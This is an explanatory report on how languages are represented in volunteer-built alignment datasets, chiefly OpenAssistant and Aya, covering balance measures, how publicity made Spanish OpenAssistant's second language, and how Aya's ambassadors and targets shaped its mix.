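# Language representation in volunteer-built and crowdsourced alignment datasets

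## What alignment datasets are and how their language balance is measured

Alignment datasets are collections of example conversations, and of judgements about answers, that developers use to turn a language model into a chat assistant. Companies keep much of this data private. Some of the best-known public collections came from volunteers, who wrote requests, answered them and ranked one another's answers on a website. The mix of languages in such a collection depends on who volunteers. More than a quarter of the messages in OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, were in Spanish, and Malagasy was the most common language in Aya, a multilingual project that published its data in 2024. The mix matters if a model learns how to behave from these examples and behaves worse in languages that have few of them. The size of this effect is hard to measure because the model has already learned from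 a far larger body of text, which has its own language imbalance.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, most of it from the web. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) followed a three-stage procedure for training it to do so, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2022.

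The procedure begins with fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) on an instruction dataset, which is a collection of requests paired with good answers. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the request is a French question about who wrote the book *La Sagouine*. The answer names Antonine Maillet, gives the year 1971 and adds that she wrote many stories about the Acadians, the French speakers of Canada's east coast. The OpenAssistant developers trained their models to predict only the answer in each pair. A pair like this one therefore shows the model both what a helpful reply looks like and what one looks like in French.

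Next comes a preference dataset, which records which of several answers to the same request people like better. OpenAssistant's data includes the question of why we can't divide by zero, with two rival explanations from contributors. Other contributors read the rival answers to a question and put them in order, and a voting rule merges their rankings into one. The developers then train a reward model, which takes a conversation and returns a single score for the last reply. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

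$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 if both answers score the same and 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher. When a request has more than two answers, the developers average the penalty over all the pairs.

In the last stage, the fine-tuned model writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the fine-tuned model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. People do not rank these answers, so if the preference dataset has few rankings in Thai, a Thai answer's score depends mostly on human rankings in other languages.

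### Who writes the items

Volunteers are only one source of alignment data, and what a language share means depends on the source. More than 13,500 people took part in OpenAssistant, and 2,997 people from 119 countries registered for Aya. They chose their languages from those each project's website offered.

Buyers of paid data choose what goes into it. The software company Databricks had its own employees write the 15,000 items of its Dolly dataset. The human-written instruction data for Meta's Llama 2 model was about 90% English, according to a comparison by Singh and colleagues. Much paid data work goes to contractors in poorer countries. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, who reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic material.

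User-generated data comes from people using chatbots, so its mix of languages depends on who uses the site. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) gathered a million conversations from 210,000 users of one public website. *ShareChat* (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms. Of these, 61.8% are in English, 18.0% are in Japanese, and every other language accounts for less than 3%.

The makers of machine-generated data can choose its language mix. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 items generated by an OpenAI model, is entirely English. Bactrian-X, which was built by machine-translating English requests into other languages, covers 52 languages, and English makes up one part in 52, or 2%. Aya is also about 2% English, but its share reflects the contributions of thousands of people whom the organisers had asked to concentrate on other languages.

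The categories overlap. OpenAssistant's volunteer data includes 8,576 messages that the project marks as machine-written, and its moderators banned people for pasting in answers from ChatGPT.

### Three measures of balance

The simplest measure is the language share, the fraction of a dataset's items that are in a given language. If language $i$ has $n_i$ items out of $N$, then

$$s_i = \frac{n_i}{N}$$

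The representation ratio compares that share with the language's share $p_i$ of some stated population:

$$R_i = \frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

A ratio of 1 means the language has as much of the data as of the population, and a ratio of 0.1 means it has a tenth as much. The effective number of languages puts the whole distribution into one figure:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The figure is 10 when a dataset is divided equally among ten languages and 1 when all of it is in one language. For an uneven split, the figure is the number of equally sized languages that would be just as concentrated.

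The dataset page for the first release of OpenAssistant (2023) lists 35 languages. The shares below are fractions of the stated total of 161,443 messages.

| Language | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 44.6% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 26.7% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 5.6% |
| German | 5,279 | 3.3% |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 3.1% |
| French | 4,251 | 2.6% |
| Thai | 3,042 | 1.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 2,969 | 1.8% |
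| Catalan | 2,260 | 1.4% |
| Korean | 1,553 | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | 1,352 | 0.8% |
| Italian | 1,320 | 0.8% |
| Japanese | 1,018 | 0.6% |
| 22 other languages | 8,407 | 5.2% |

Message counts for the less represented languages range from 952 for Vietnamese and 947 for Basque, through 666 for Arabic and 82 for Bengali, to 19 for Slovak. Hindi and Swahili do not appear. The rows add up to 160,519, which is 924 short of the stated total, and there is no explanation on the page for the difference.

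The effective number of languages in the full table is 3.6 (3.57 or 3.61, depending on the total used as the divisor), so the 35 languages are about as concentrated as three or four equal ones. Counting only the English and Spanish shares in the formula would give 3.7, and including the other 33 languages lowers this by only about 0.1. The measure captures dominance well, but a project could add fifty small languages and hardly change it. The same formula gives about 2.4 for ShareChat.

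The representation ratio depends heavily on the population used for comparison. Wilson and colleagues put English at 18.5% of the world's speakers, Chinese at 14.3% and Spanish at 6.8%. Against those figures, OpenAssistant has a ratio of 2.4 for English, 0.2 for Chinese and 3.9 for Spanish. Wilson and colleagues also give each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many developers draw pretraining text. English makes up 42.1% of those pages, Chinese 5.6% and Spanish 4.4%, which gives ratios of 1.1, 0.55 and 6.1. OpenAssistant's surplus of English therefore looks much like the surplus of English online. Its surplus of Spanish has no such parallel, and much of it comes from publicity in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community.

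A third candidate for comparison is the people who use assistants. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* reports OpenAI data showing that more than half of ChatGPT's active users on consumer plans now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. OpenAssistant's 55% share of non-English messages would match that audience overall, but its 0.4% share of Arabic would be too low for one of the audience's most common languages.

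### What counts as an item

All of these figures count messages, including requests that nobody answered. OpenAssistant stores its data as conversation trees, in which an opening request can have several replies and each reply can have its own follow-ups. Of its 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only an opening request. These make up nearly a third of all messages and are of little use for teaching a model how to reply. The project recommends training on the 10,364 finished trees, which hold 88,838 messages.

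Italian's share appears to depend on what is counted. It has 0.8% of all messages. *Cerbero-7B* (2023), which describes an Italian chat model, found 111 Italian trees with 554 messages in the dataset. These probably come from the finished export, in which case Italian has 0.6% of the finished messages but 1.1% of the finished trees, because its conversations are shorter than average. The ranking of the larger languages is steadier. *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (2023) reports that the most frequent languages after English were Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French in the 9,846 top-rated conversations that developers used to train a model called Guanaco. The full table lists these languages in the same order.

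Published figures for English also disagree. Singh and colleagues give 42.8%, against 44.6% in the table, and cite the OpenAssistant paper without saying how they counted. That paper includes a chart, but its text gives no percentage for English. Singh and colleagues may have excluded the 8,576 machine-written messages, which would give 42.8% if about 6,500 of them were in English, though no published table confirms that. Kilcher and colleagues write that English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian make up over 83% of messages, where the table gives 80%, so they may have counted a different subset. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports 22,850 English items among 55,507 user requests, or 41.2%. That total looks too high. The published collection settings called for one follow-up per assistant reply. Under those settings, requests can outnumber replies only by the one opening request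 in each tree, so the finished trees could hold at most about 49,600 requests. These gaps don't change the overall balance much, but a difference of two or three points between two sources on OpenAssistant is evidence only that they counted differently.

A dataset's language balance can look very different when measured by annotators instead of items. In Aya, English had 130 annotators, more than any other language, and 95 of them were writing in a second language. English accounts for about 8% of all annotator places across the 65 languages but 2.05% of the items.

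Answer length also affects the measured balance between languages. Singh and colleagues found that Japanese answers in Aya are on average 31% shorter than the requests, while Yoruba answers are about 26 times as long as theirs. Counting words or characters would therefore give Yoruba a much larger share than counting items does. Character and token counts are also hard to compare across scripts (tokens are the short pieces into which a model cuts text). In an example from Roy and Roy's *Structural Silence* (2026), a phrase that takes five tokens in English takes thirteen in Bengali.

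A language label also doesn't show which varieties of the language a dataset contains. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted American and British forms in 21 public datasets for fine-tuning and preference training. American forms were more common in every dataset, making up 76% of matches overall and 87% in preference data about safety.

### Why speakers and data come apart

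Researchers usually sort languages by how much digital material they have. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard grouping. It divides languages into six classes based on how many labelled datasets each has in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it has, as a stand-in for raw text.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
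|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Later work often groups these six classes into three. Singh and colleagues call classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 high-resource. These labels don't depend on how many people speak a language. Joshi and colleagues open their paper by comparing two official national languages. One has about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other has about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The first has about 1.6 times as many speakers as the second, but more than 360 times as many articles.

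Bengali is the most striking case among languages with many speakers. Roy and Roy report that it has roughly 285 million speakers, nearly 4% of humanity, but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. They attribute this gap to the economics of producing content, the concentration of the technology industry in English-speaking places and a lack of sustained investment by institutions. In the Aya grouping, Bengali is a mid-resource language, while Basque, which is native to one small region of Spain and France, is high-resource. OpenAssistant has more than eleven times as many messages in Basque as in Bengali.

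The classes describe the data available for research in 2020, before chat assistants existed. They are still a rough guide to how much pretraining text a language is likely to have, which can differ from how much alignment data it has. Malagasy, for example, is low-resource by this grouping but has the most data of any language in Aya.

### Concentration across many datasets

OpenAssistant and Aya are unusual in having much data in languages other than English. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) examined two popular open fine-tuning mixtures, Tulu and SmolTalk. Both are overwhelmingly English. SmolTalk is 99.3% English, so its effective number of languages is 1.01.

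The broadest evidence comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective that traces where training data comes from. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), found representation heavily skewed to English and Western European languages. It added that where a country of the Global South did seem to have its languages covered, the text almost always came from North American or European creators and websites. For a second audit, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, went through 3,717 text datasets for fine-tuning and preference training, covering 502 languages. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income:

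$$G = 1 - 2\int_0^1 L(p)\,dp$$

Here $L(p)$ is the share of the data that comes from the fraction $p$ of languages with the least data. The value is 0 when all languages have the same amount of data and close to 1 when almost all the data is in a few languages.

The number of languages in public datasets rose steeply over the decade, with jumps when large multilingual collections appeared. The concentration of individual languages did not improve significantly after 2013, and the coefficients stayed above 0.7. Only when the auditors grouped text by language family did they find any improvement. Their explanation is that a handful of big projects pull the distribution towards equality while most new datasets still contain a single language. (Their often-quoted figure of 0.92 for text concerns the countries of the organisations that make datasets, not languages.)

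OpenAssistant's 35 languages give a Gini coefficient of 0.83. Adding a language with very few items raises the coefficient, because it adds another language with a tiny share of the data. A decade of adding small languages could therefore leave the coefficient unchanged even as more people found their language in the data. So the audit is solid evidence that the large languages kept their lead, but weaker evidence that nothing improved for the small ones.

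Wilson and colleagues measured language balance more broadly but less precisely, using the metadata of about 554,000 datasets of every kind on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. English accounts for 57.4% of the volume, more than its share of the web, while Chinese accounts for 1.0% and Spanish for 0.2%. Uploaders supply the language tags themselves and often leave them out, so the smaller figures deserve some caution. Even so, the Spanish share is much smaller than the 26.7% in OpenAssistant.

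### An accounting identity

The number of items a language ends up with in a crowdsourced dataset can be broken into four factors:

$$\text{items} = \text{speakers reached} \times \text{fraction who join} \times \text{items per contributor} \times \text{fraction kept after filtering}$$

This identity is true by definition for any dataset, because each factor's denominator cancels against the quantity before it. It helps separate explanations that people often conflate. A language may have little data because few of its speakers heard of the project, because those who heard had no time or no internet connection, because they joined and soon left, or because reviewers rejected their work. Modest disadvantages compound because the factors multiply. A language at half the level of another on all four factors ends up with a sixteenth as many items.

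Some of the factors are known for OpenAssistant as a whole. Its volunteers wrote about 153,000 messages, an average of about eleven each. About 55% of all messages ended up in finished trees. For Italian, the share is 42% under the assumption made earlier.

The average per contributor can mislead, because Kilcher and colleagues report that a small number of very active users supplied a significant part of the dataset. An extreme case of this pattern comes from speech data. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) studied the Pashto part of Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers, and found a Gini coefficient of 0.941 across 6,654 speakers. When contributions are that uneven, one very active volunteer joining or leaving can change a small language's total more than a hundred ordinary recruits would.

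The factors are also not independent. A burst of publicity may multiply the number of people reached while bringing in many who write one message and never return. The first factor, the number of people reached, usually goes unrecorded because websites log only those who register. For OpenAssistant, the nearest substitute is a chart of views of YouTube videos about the project, which Kilcher and colleagues show alongside the growth of its online community.

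## How publicity made Spanish the second language of OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant was an attempt to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, and its website began collecting messages on 16 January 2023. In *OpenAssistant*, Hahn names as its driving force the developer Andreas Köpf and Yannic Kilcher, who already had a following for his YouTube videos about AI. They worked with LAION, a German non-profit association whose image datasets had made the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. Contributors were unpaid, so the mix of languages depended on who heard about the project and who chose to return.

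### From prompt to finished conversation

The organisers split the work into small tasks so that little would be lost when a volunteer left halfway. Volunteers could choose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted towards what the project needed most.

A volunteer began each conversation by writing an opening request, or prompt. Under the settings that Kilcher and colleagues published, three volunteers reviewed it for spam, personal information, hate speech and text in the wrong language, and rated its quality. People liked writing prompts so much that the project had far more than it could use, so a lottery drew a limited number of approved prompts at a time. Other volunteers played the assistant and wrote up to two rival replies to each prompt drawn, and someone playing the user wrote a follow-up to each reply. Every new message also went through three reviews. Finally,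 three volunteers ranked each set of rival replies.

The target was nine messages per conversation tree. A tree reaches that size if the prompt gets two replies, each reply gets one follow-up and each follow-up gets two replies. Completing it takes nine written messages, 27 reviews and nine rankings, or 45 tasks. Volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, about 46 each, so one finished tree took roughly as much work as the average volunteer did in total. The figure of 45 is only a rough guide because the organisers changed the settings along the way. But no volunteer could have finished a tree alone under any similar settings, because most of the tasks involve judging other people's writing.

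Most prompts never grew into complete trees. The first release, which covers the period to 12 April 2023, has 10,968 complete trees and 52,159 that consist of a single prompt. (After removing spam and deleted messages, the project recommends the remaining 10,364 complete trees for training.) In a discussion on Reddit's machine-learning forum in early 2023, a volunteer writing as coconautico warned that the proportion of complete trees would not rise much unless many more people ranked replies. Another commenter thought that writing an assistant's reply was orders of magnitude harder than labelling a message or thinking up a prompt, because it often meant researching the answer.

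### Languages with too few people

Each of these tasks needs someone who reads the language. If a language has a few enthusiasts who write prompts but almost nobody to answer and rank, its prompts pile up and the lottery can't move them forward. The project's final release, OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, gives message counts by language for both all trees and finished ones, so readers can see this effect.

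| Language | All messages | In finished trees | In other trees | Finished share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85,115 | 64,513 | 20,602 | 76% |
| Spanish | 47,513 | 28,199 | 19,314 | 59% |
| Russian | 15,990 | 13,935 | 2,055 | 87% |
| Chinese | 11,205 | 8,615 | 2,590 | 77% |
| French | 5,841 | 3,880 | 1,961 | 66% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 4,540 | 2,699 | 1,841 | 59% |
| Japanese | 1,904 | 788 | 1,116 | 41% |
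| Korean | 1,635 | 24 | 1,611 | 1% |
| Esperanto | 1,405 | 295 | 1,110 | 21% |
| Dutch | 1,354 | 72 | 1,282 | 5% |
| Arabic | 1,274 | 80 | 1,194 | 6% |
| Basque | 995 | 274 | 721 | 28% |
| Swedish | 763 | 1 | 762 | 0% |

Apart from English and Spanish, these languages have fairly similar amounts of unfinished material. Korean has 1,611 such messages and Russian has 2,055. However, Russian has 13,935 messages in finished trees, while Korean has 24. Korean speakers wrote prompts, but hardly any of them became conversations. Of the 41 languages in the final release, 13 have no messages in finished trees, and Swedish and Bengali have one each.

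One of the site's rules helps to explain why the backlogs of unfinished material are so similar in size. Once more than 1,000 approved prompts in a language were waiting in the lottery, the site stopped accepting new ones. In languages with too few people to write replies, the backlog therefore stayed at around that level. English and Spanish have far more unfinished material than the rule would allow, presumably because volunteers wrote much of it before the organisers set the limit at 1,000.

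The table shows no clear size threshold for completion. Basque has fewer messages than Korean, Dutch or Arabic but more than three times as many in finished trees as any of them. Esperanto, which has few speakers, also did better than all three. This is probably because completion depends on how many people are active in the same weeks, which the total number of messages doesn't measure. Size and completion are also linked in part because every finished tree adds several messages to its language's total.

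The bottleneck makes the usable data more concentrated than the raw data. The effective number of languages in the final release is 4.3 for all messages and 3.5 for messages in finished trees. A developer who followed the project's advice and trained only on finished trees would get almost no Korean or Arabic.

Spanish is closer to English in number of conversations than in number of messages. *OpenAssistant TOP-1 Conversation Threads*, an export from August 2023, has 12,947 training examples, each the best-rated path through a tree. A Spanish-only version has 4,295, a third as many. For English, *Dataset Card for "oasst2_top1_en"* lists 5,419 examples from the final release. That is about four Spanish conversations for every five in English, though the comparison is approximate because the dates differ and outside users made both single-language versions. Spanish has well under half as many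 finished messages as English, so its trees must be much shorter on average.

### Points, leaderboards and a few very active people

The site awarded points for tasks, and gave more for writing an assistant's reply than for writing a prompt. Points raised a volunteer's level and counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. In its description of itself, *Open Assistant*, the project also promised merchandise to the top contributors.

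Volunteers received many of their points later, and only if other people responded to their work. A reply written as the assistant earned extra points when other users marked it as genuine and ranked it highly. Spanish had thousands of messages in circulation, so somebody would soon rate the reply. In Finnish the same reply could go unrated for months, so its writer would have less reason to return. This would magnify a language's early lead, because more active people mean faster rewards and more finished conversations, which keep people active. The effect follows from the rules, but Kilcher and colleagues did not measure it or report how long volunteers stayed in each language.

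Very active users could also magnify a language's lead. The first release contained 43,061 Spanish messages, which would have taken about 3,800 people at the average of about eleven messages per volunteer, but only 430 people at 100 messages each. Kilcher and colleagues chart how unequal contributions were across the whole project but don't divide the chart by language, so the Spanish messages could have come from thousands of people or a few hundred. Every message in the released data carries an anonymous user number, so counting the Spanish contributors could settle this.

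The project's survey of its contributors is of limited help here. The organisers announced it on their Discord server and received 270 answers, from about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues' figures for annotators, 89.1% male with a median age of 26, come from this survey. About 41% of respondents had never contributed to a community project before, which suggests that the publicity reached beyond the usual open-source contributors. More than 95% were glad they had taken part, although 41% found the tasks repetitive.

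Kilcher and colleagues point out that the survey method favoured people who used Discord and were active around the time of the announcement. Someone who watched a video, wrote three prompts and left would probably never have seen the survey. Such people matter most for judging the effect of publicity, so the 95% figure is little help in explaining why others stopped. The published results break down motivation and familiarity with AI by level of education, but not by language.

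### The promotion in Spanish

Kilcher and colleagues say English led because the community around the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine-learning world. They say Spanish came second because prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community publicised the project. In their acknowledgements, they thank one of these figures, Carlos Santana, for promoting the collection platform on a large scale to Spanish speakers. The thanks are in Spanish and, according to a footnote, were translated from English by OpenAssistant itself.

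Carlos Santana Vega runs Dot CSV, a YouTube channel that explains AI in Spanish to a general audience. According to *Post 9*, an entry on a personal blog, he made a video explaining how to take part in OpenAssistant, and Spanish speakers then overtook English speakers in the amount of data they created. The post doesn't include the video's date or audience size, and it's unclear whether Spanish led in total or only after the video.

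In the Reddit appeal, which fits this account, coconautico wrote that all the data so far had come from people who spoke Spanish or English, and asked speakers of other languages to join. The collection then held about 50,000 responses, according to one commenter. Coconautico was probably simplifying, since the April release has more than 9,000 messages in Russian and 5,000 in German. Even so, Spanish was evidently one of the two main languages well before the first release.

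It was also well before the project's largest wave of attention on YouTube. In *OpenAssistant Storms YouTube!*, Maguire describes many videos appearing after the April release of the dataset, the models and a working chatbot. Yet the project collected far fewer messages after April than before. Santana's video had explained how to contribute, while many viewers of the later videos may only have wanted to try the chatbot. If so, the effect of publicity on a dataset depends on what it encourages people to do as well as on how many people see it.

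### Could the number of Spanish speakers explain it?

The organisers credit publicity for Spanish coming second, but they didn't test that explanation. Spanish might have come second even without it, because it has so many speakers online. If that were the reason, other large languages should have been about as well represented relative to their number of speakers online.

*Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) lists the number of speakers and the share of the Common Crawl web archive for several of these languages. The table below compares both figures with the message counts in the first release.

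| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of web text | Messages per million speakers | Messages per percentage point of web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,132 | 44.5% | 64 | 1,620 |
| Spanish | 595 | 4.59% | 72 | 9,380 |
| Russian | 258 | 5.95% | 35 | 1,530 |
| German | 135 | 5.26% | 39 | 1,000 |
| French | 321 | 4.31% | 13 | 990 |
| Portuguese | 274 | 1.95% | 11 | 1,520 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.42% | 5 | 1,120 |
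| Japanese | 126 | 5.16% | 8 | 200 |

Web presence predicts the number of messages fairly well for six of the eight languages, which all have between about 990 and 1,620 messages per percentage point of web presence. Japanese falls far below that range, and Spanish has almost six times as many messages per point as the highest of the six. Spanish also has more messages per speaker than English, although the project started in English.

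French and Portuguese are the closest comparisons, since both have hundreds of millions of speakers across several continents. If Spanish speakers had contributed at the French or Portuguese rate, by either measure, the first release would contain between 4,500 and 7,900 Spanish messages, but it contains 43,061. The size of the language accounts for less than a fifth of that total, and something particular to Spanish must explain the rest.

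Arabic and Hindi are also evidence that having many speakers is not enough for a language to get many messages. Arabic has several hundred million speakers but only 666 messages in the first release. Hindi has about as many speakers as Spanish but does not appear in that release's list and has only 14 messages in the final release. These comparisons are weaker, though, because many Hindi speakers use English online and internet access varies widely among Arabic-speaking countries.

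A comparison with people who used chatbots in the same year avoids some of these problems. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a collection of conversations from a public chat site, the five most common languages were English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, in that order. OpenAssistant, by contrast, has more than 14 times as many messages in Spanish as in Brazilian Portuguese. Chatting takes less commitment than volunteering, and the chat site may have had its own publicity in Portuguese, but neither seems enough to explain a gap that large.

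Message counts in other languages of Spain also hint at the effect of publicity. The first release has 2,260 messages in Catalan, more than in Korean, Italian or Japanese, and 947 in Basque, more than in Arabic. Most Catalan and Basque speakers in Spain also speak Spanish, so a Spanish-language video would have reached them too. But groups that promote Catalan and Basque online could equally have brought them in.

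This evidence makes it very unlikely that population alone explains Spanish's second place. It does not establish that Santana's video was the cause, because other Spanish-language publicity or a core of unusually dedicated volunteers would produce the same totals. These explanations are also compatible, since the dedicated volunteers may have found the project through a video.

### What the timestamps could show

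Every message in the public files has a creation time, a language tag and a user number. Anyone who knows when a video or appeal appeared could compare the weeks before and after it. New contributors are a better thing to count than messages, because publicity acts on the number of people who join, and one prolific writer can distort a message count. A suitable measure compares the growth in newcomers for Spanish with the growth for a language that had no such promotion, such as Portuguese:

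$$D = \log\frac{n_{\text{Spanish, after}}}{n_{\text{Spanish, before}}} - \log\frac{n_{\text{Portuguese, after}}}{n_{\text{Portuguese, before}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who wrote their first message in that language during the period. If both languages grew at the same rate, $D$ is zero. If Spanish newcomers increased tenfold while Portuguese newcomers doubled, $D$ is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Subtracting the Portuguese growth removes anything that affected both languages, such as worldwide news about ChatGPT. A jump that began on the day of the video and faded over the next few weeks would be strong evidence for the organisers' explanation, but steady growth from January on would count against it.

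Nobody appears to have published such a count. Kilcher and colleagues came closest when they concluded from their charts of community growth and video views that certain media events had influenced the project's development. But the charts cover the project as a whole, not individual languages.

### How the shares moved by the final release

The two releases allow a much cruder before-and-after comparison. The first ends on 12 April 2023 and the second on 5 November 2023, so the difference in their message counts is the net number added over those seven months.

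| Language | Messages to April | Share | Added by November | Share of additions | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71,956 | 44.6% | 13,159 | 27.9% | 40.8% |
| Spanish | 43,061 | 26.7% | 4,452 | 9.4% | 22.8% |
| Russian | 9,089 | 5.6% | 6,901 | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| Chinese | 4,962 | 3.1% | 6,243 | 13.2% | 5.4% |
| German | 5,279 | 3.3% | 3,119 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| French | 4,251 | 2.6% | 1,590 | 3.4% | 2.8% |

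Spanish made up more than a quarter of the data collected by April but less than a tenth of what was collected afterwards, when it ranked behind Russian and Chinese. Collection slowed in every large language. Spanish fell from about 500 messages a day to 22, a factor of 23, while English fell by a factor of 13, Russian by 3 and Chinese by 2. If *Post 9* is right that Spanish was once ahead of English, its position relative to English had begun to slip before April.

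One would expect this pattern if a burst of publicity brought in many people who did not stay. The limit on waiting prompts complicates this interpretation, because English and Spanish both had large backlogs and the site would have stopped asking for new prompts in either language. The limit could explain why both fell faster than Russian and Chinese, but it does not so easily explain why Spanish fell faster than English.

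The later volunteers also did different work, mostly completing conversations. Lone prompts dropped from 52,159 to 44,550, while finished trees gained about 46,000 messages, nearly as many as the whole dataset gained. This work favoured languages that still had an active group of contributors. Esperanto grew from 59 messages to 1,405 in the same months. Kilcher and colleagues explain only the English and Spanish figures, so the growth in Russian, Chinese and Esperanto has no published explanation.

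Collection ended soon afterwards. Kilcher announced in a video on 24 October 2023 that the project was closing (Willison, 2023, *OpenAssistant is Completed*). Other teams had already used its data to train their models, and the organisers could no longer justify the work of running the site and its moderation teams. Spanish was still the second language, with almost three times as many messages as Russian, mostly because of messages its speakers had written in the first three months.

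## How volunteer organisers shaped the languages of the Aya dataset

Aya's organisers recruited for each language separately and asked contributors to concentrate on languages other than English, whereas OpenAssistant's surplus of Spanish was unplanned. Cohere For AI, the non-profit research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, led the project. According to the lab's *The Aya Movement at a glance*, the idea came from its online community of independent researchers, whose members wanted better language technology for their own regions. *About Aya* (2023), the lab's public call for volunteers, invited teachers, linguists and anyone else fluent in another language to take part, whether or not they knew anything about AI.

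Volunteers collected the data between June and December 2023. The dataset has 204,114 items in 65 languages. The organisers had planned for the 101 languages that Google's multilingual model mT5 covers.

An Aya item needed only one person to write a request and its answer, whereas an OpenAssistant conversation needed several people. A single volunteer could therefore produce usable data for a language in Aya, and in a few cases one did.

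### Recruiting one language at a time

The organisers divided the languages, except English, into four regions and recruited six volunteers as regional leads. Africa had one lead for 14 planned languages, Asia had one for 41, Europe had two for 42, and Latin America had two for 4.

The leads chose language ambassadors, volunteers who each recruited and supported contributors for one language. Ambassadors had to be native speakers. During the project, 84 people held the role. Some languages had more than one ambassador and others had none.

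Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide* advised ambassadors to start with friends and colleagues, then to post on social media and write tutorials in their own language. It also suggested holding an event every week or two, because many people like the project when they first hear about it but have no time to contribute then, and an event gives them a date to come back. The project ran on Discord, a chat platform, but ambassadors could set up a WhatsApp or Facebook group if their community preferred one.

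At first, people could register only with a Discord account, but Singh and colleagues found that in some countries few people used Discord or could access it. Registrations from several new countries jumped once the site also accepted Google accounts.

Ambassadors met the regional leads every week. New contributors had a weekly welcome session, where they wrote their first items together and could ask for help. According to Aya's page for newcomers, it was held on Wednesdays at 1 p.m. US Eastern time, which is late evening in India and after midnight in Malaysia. Ambassadors also ran online datathons, where speakers of one language wrote items together, and these also welcomed newcomers who could not attend the main session.

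This structure seems to have got a lot of work out of each volunteer. The dataset's documentation lists 2,007 contributors out of 2,997 people who registered, so about a third seem to have contributed nothing to the released dataset. The others averaged about 102 items each, compared with about eleven messages per OpenAssistant volunteer. An Aya item contains two messages, and many items are edits of existing text, but these differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

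One ambassador, who represented Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, described the work in *An inspiring open science journey to remember*, an essay written hours before the dataset came out. The ambassador had filled in a form after seeing a message on Discord in May 2023. According to an email in June, the role involved attending a weekly meeting and helping with publicity. The site already had Sinhala items to edit, but they were machine translations and most made little sense. By the end of September the Sinhala group realised it was working too slowly. It charted its goal, several contributors helped to spread the word, and over the next three months the group passed its targets of 4,000 new items and 5,000 edited ones. The new items alone nearly match the whole English part of the dataset, which has about 4,200.

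The account is some evidence that organising made a difference, because the number of Sinhala speakers did not change in September. The approaching deadline may also have helped. The account describes a success and comes from the person responsible for the language, and ambassadors whose languages stalled have published no similar accounts.

### Equal targets, points and gifts

The organisers set the same goals for every language and told ambassadors to break them into weekly goals. If the shared goals matched the Sinhala targets, meeting them in all 101 languages would have produced 404,000 new items. Volunteers wrote 138,844, about a third of that.

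Setting the same target for every language favours balance even when most languages miss it. An ambassador for a small language has as much to collect as an ambassador for a large one, and there is little benefit in going far past the target for a large language. With only an overall target, the organisers could have reached it fastest by recruiting in whichever language already had the most volunteers.

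Contributors could write new items, edit existing ones or rate other people's edits. The site gave two points for a new item and up to three for an edit: one for rating the existing text, one for changing the request and one for changing the answer. People could filter the leaderboard by language, so Wolof speakers could compete among themselves. Every day a Discord bot posted the top ten contributors, the totals for each region and the number of days left.

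Points mostly reward quantity. Halfway through the project, the organisers added a score that also depended on other contributors' opinions:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\ \hat{Q}-3)\times E \;+\; \frac{T_+}{T}\times C$$

Here $E$ is the number of edits a person has made and $\hat{Q}$ is the average rating of those edits, from 1 to 5. $C$ is the number of new items the person has written, $T$ is how many of them received feedback and $T_+$ is how many received positive feedback. A rating of 3 means an edit made no noticeable difference, so someone whose edits average 3 gets no credit for them. Someone with 100 edits rated 4 on average and 100 new items with 80% approval scores 180. After the change, answers became much longer and people contributed more.

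Contributors who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates, and Aya clothing if the organisers could deliver it. Sending one T-shirt to Palestine would have cost about $294.

### The resulting mix of languages

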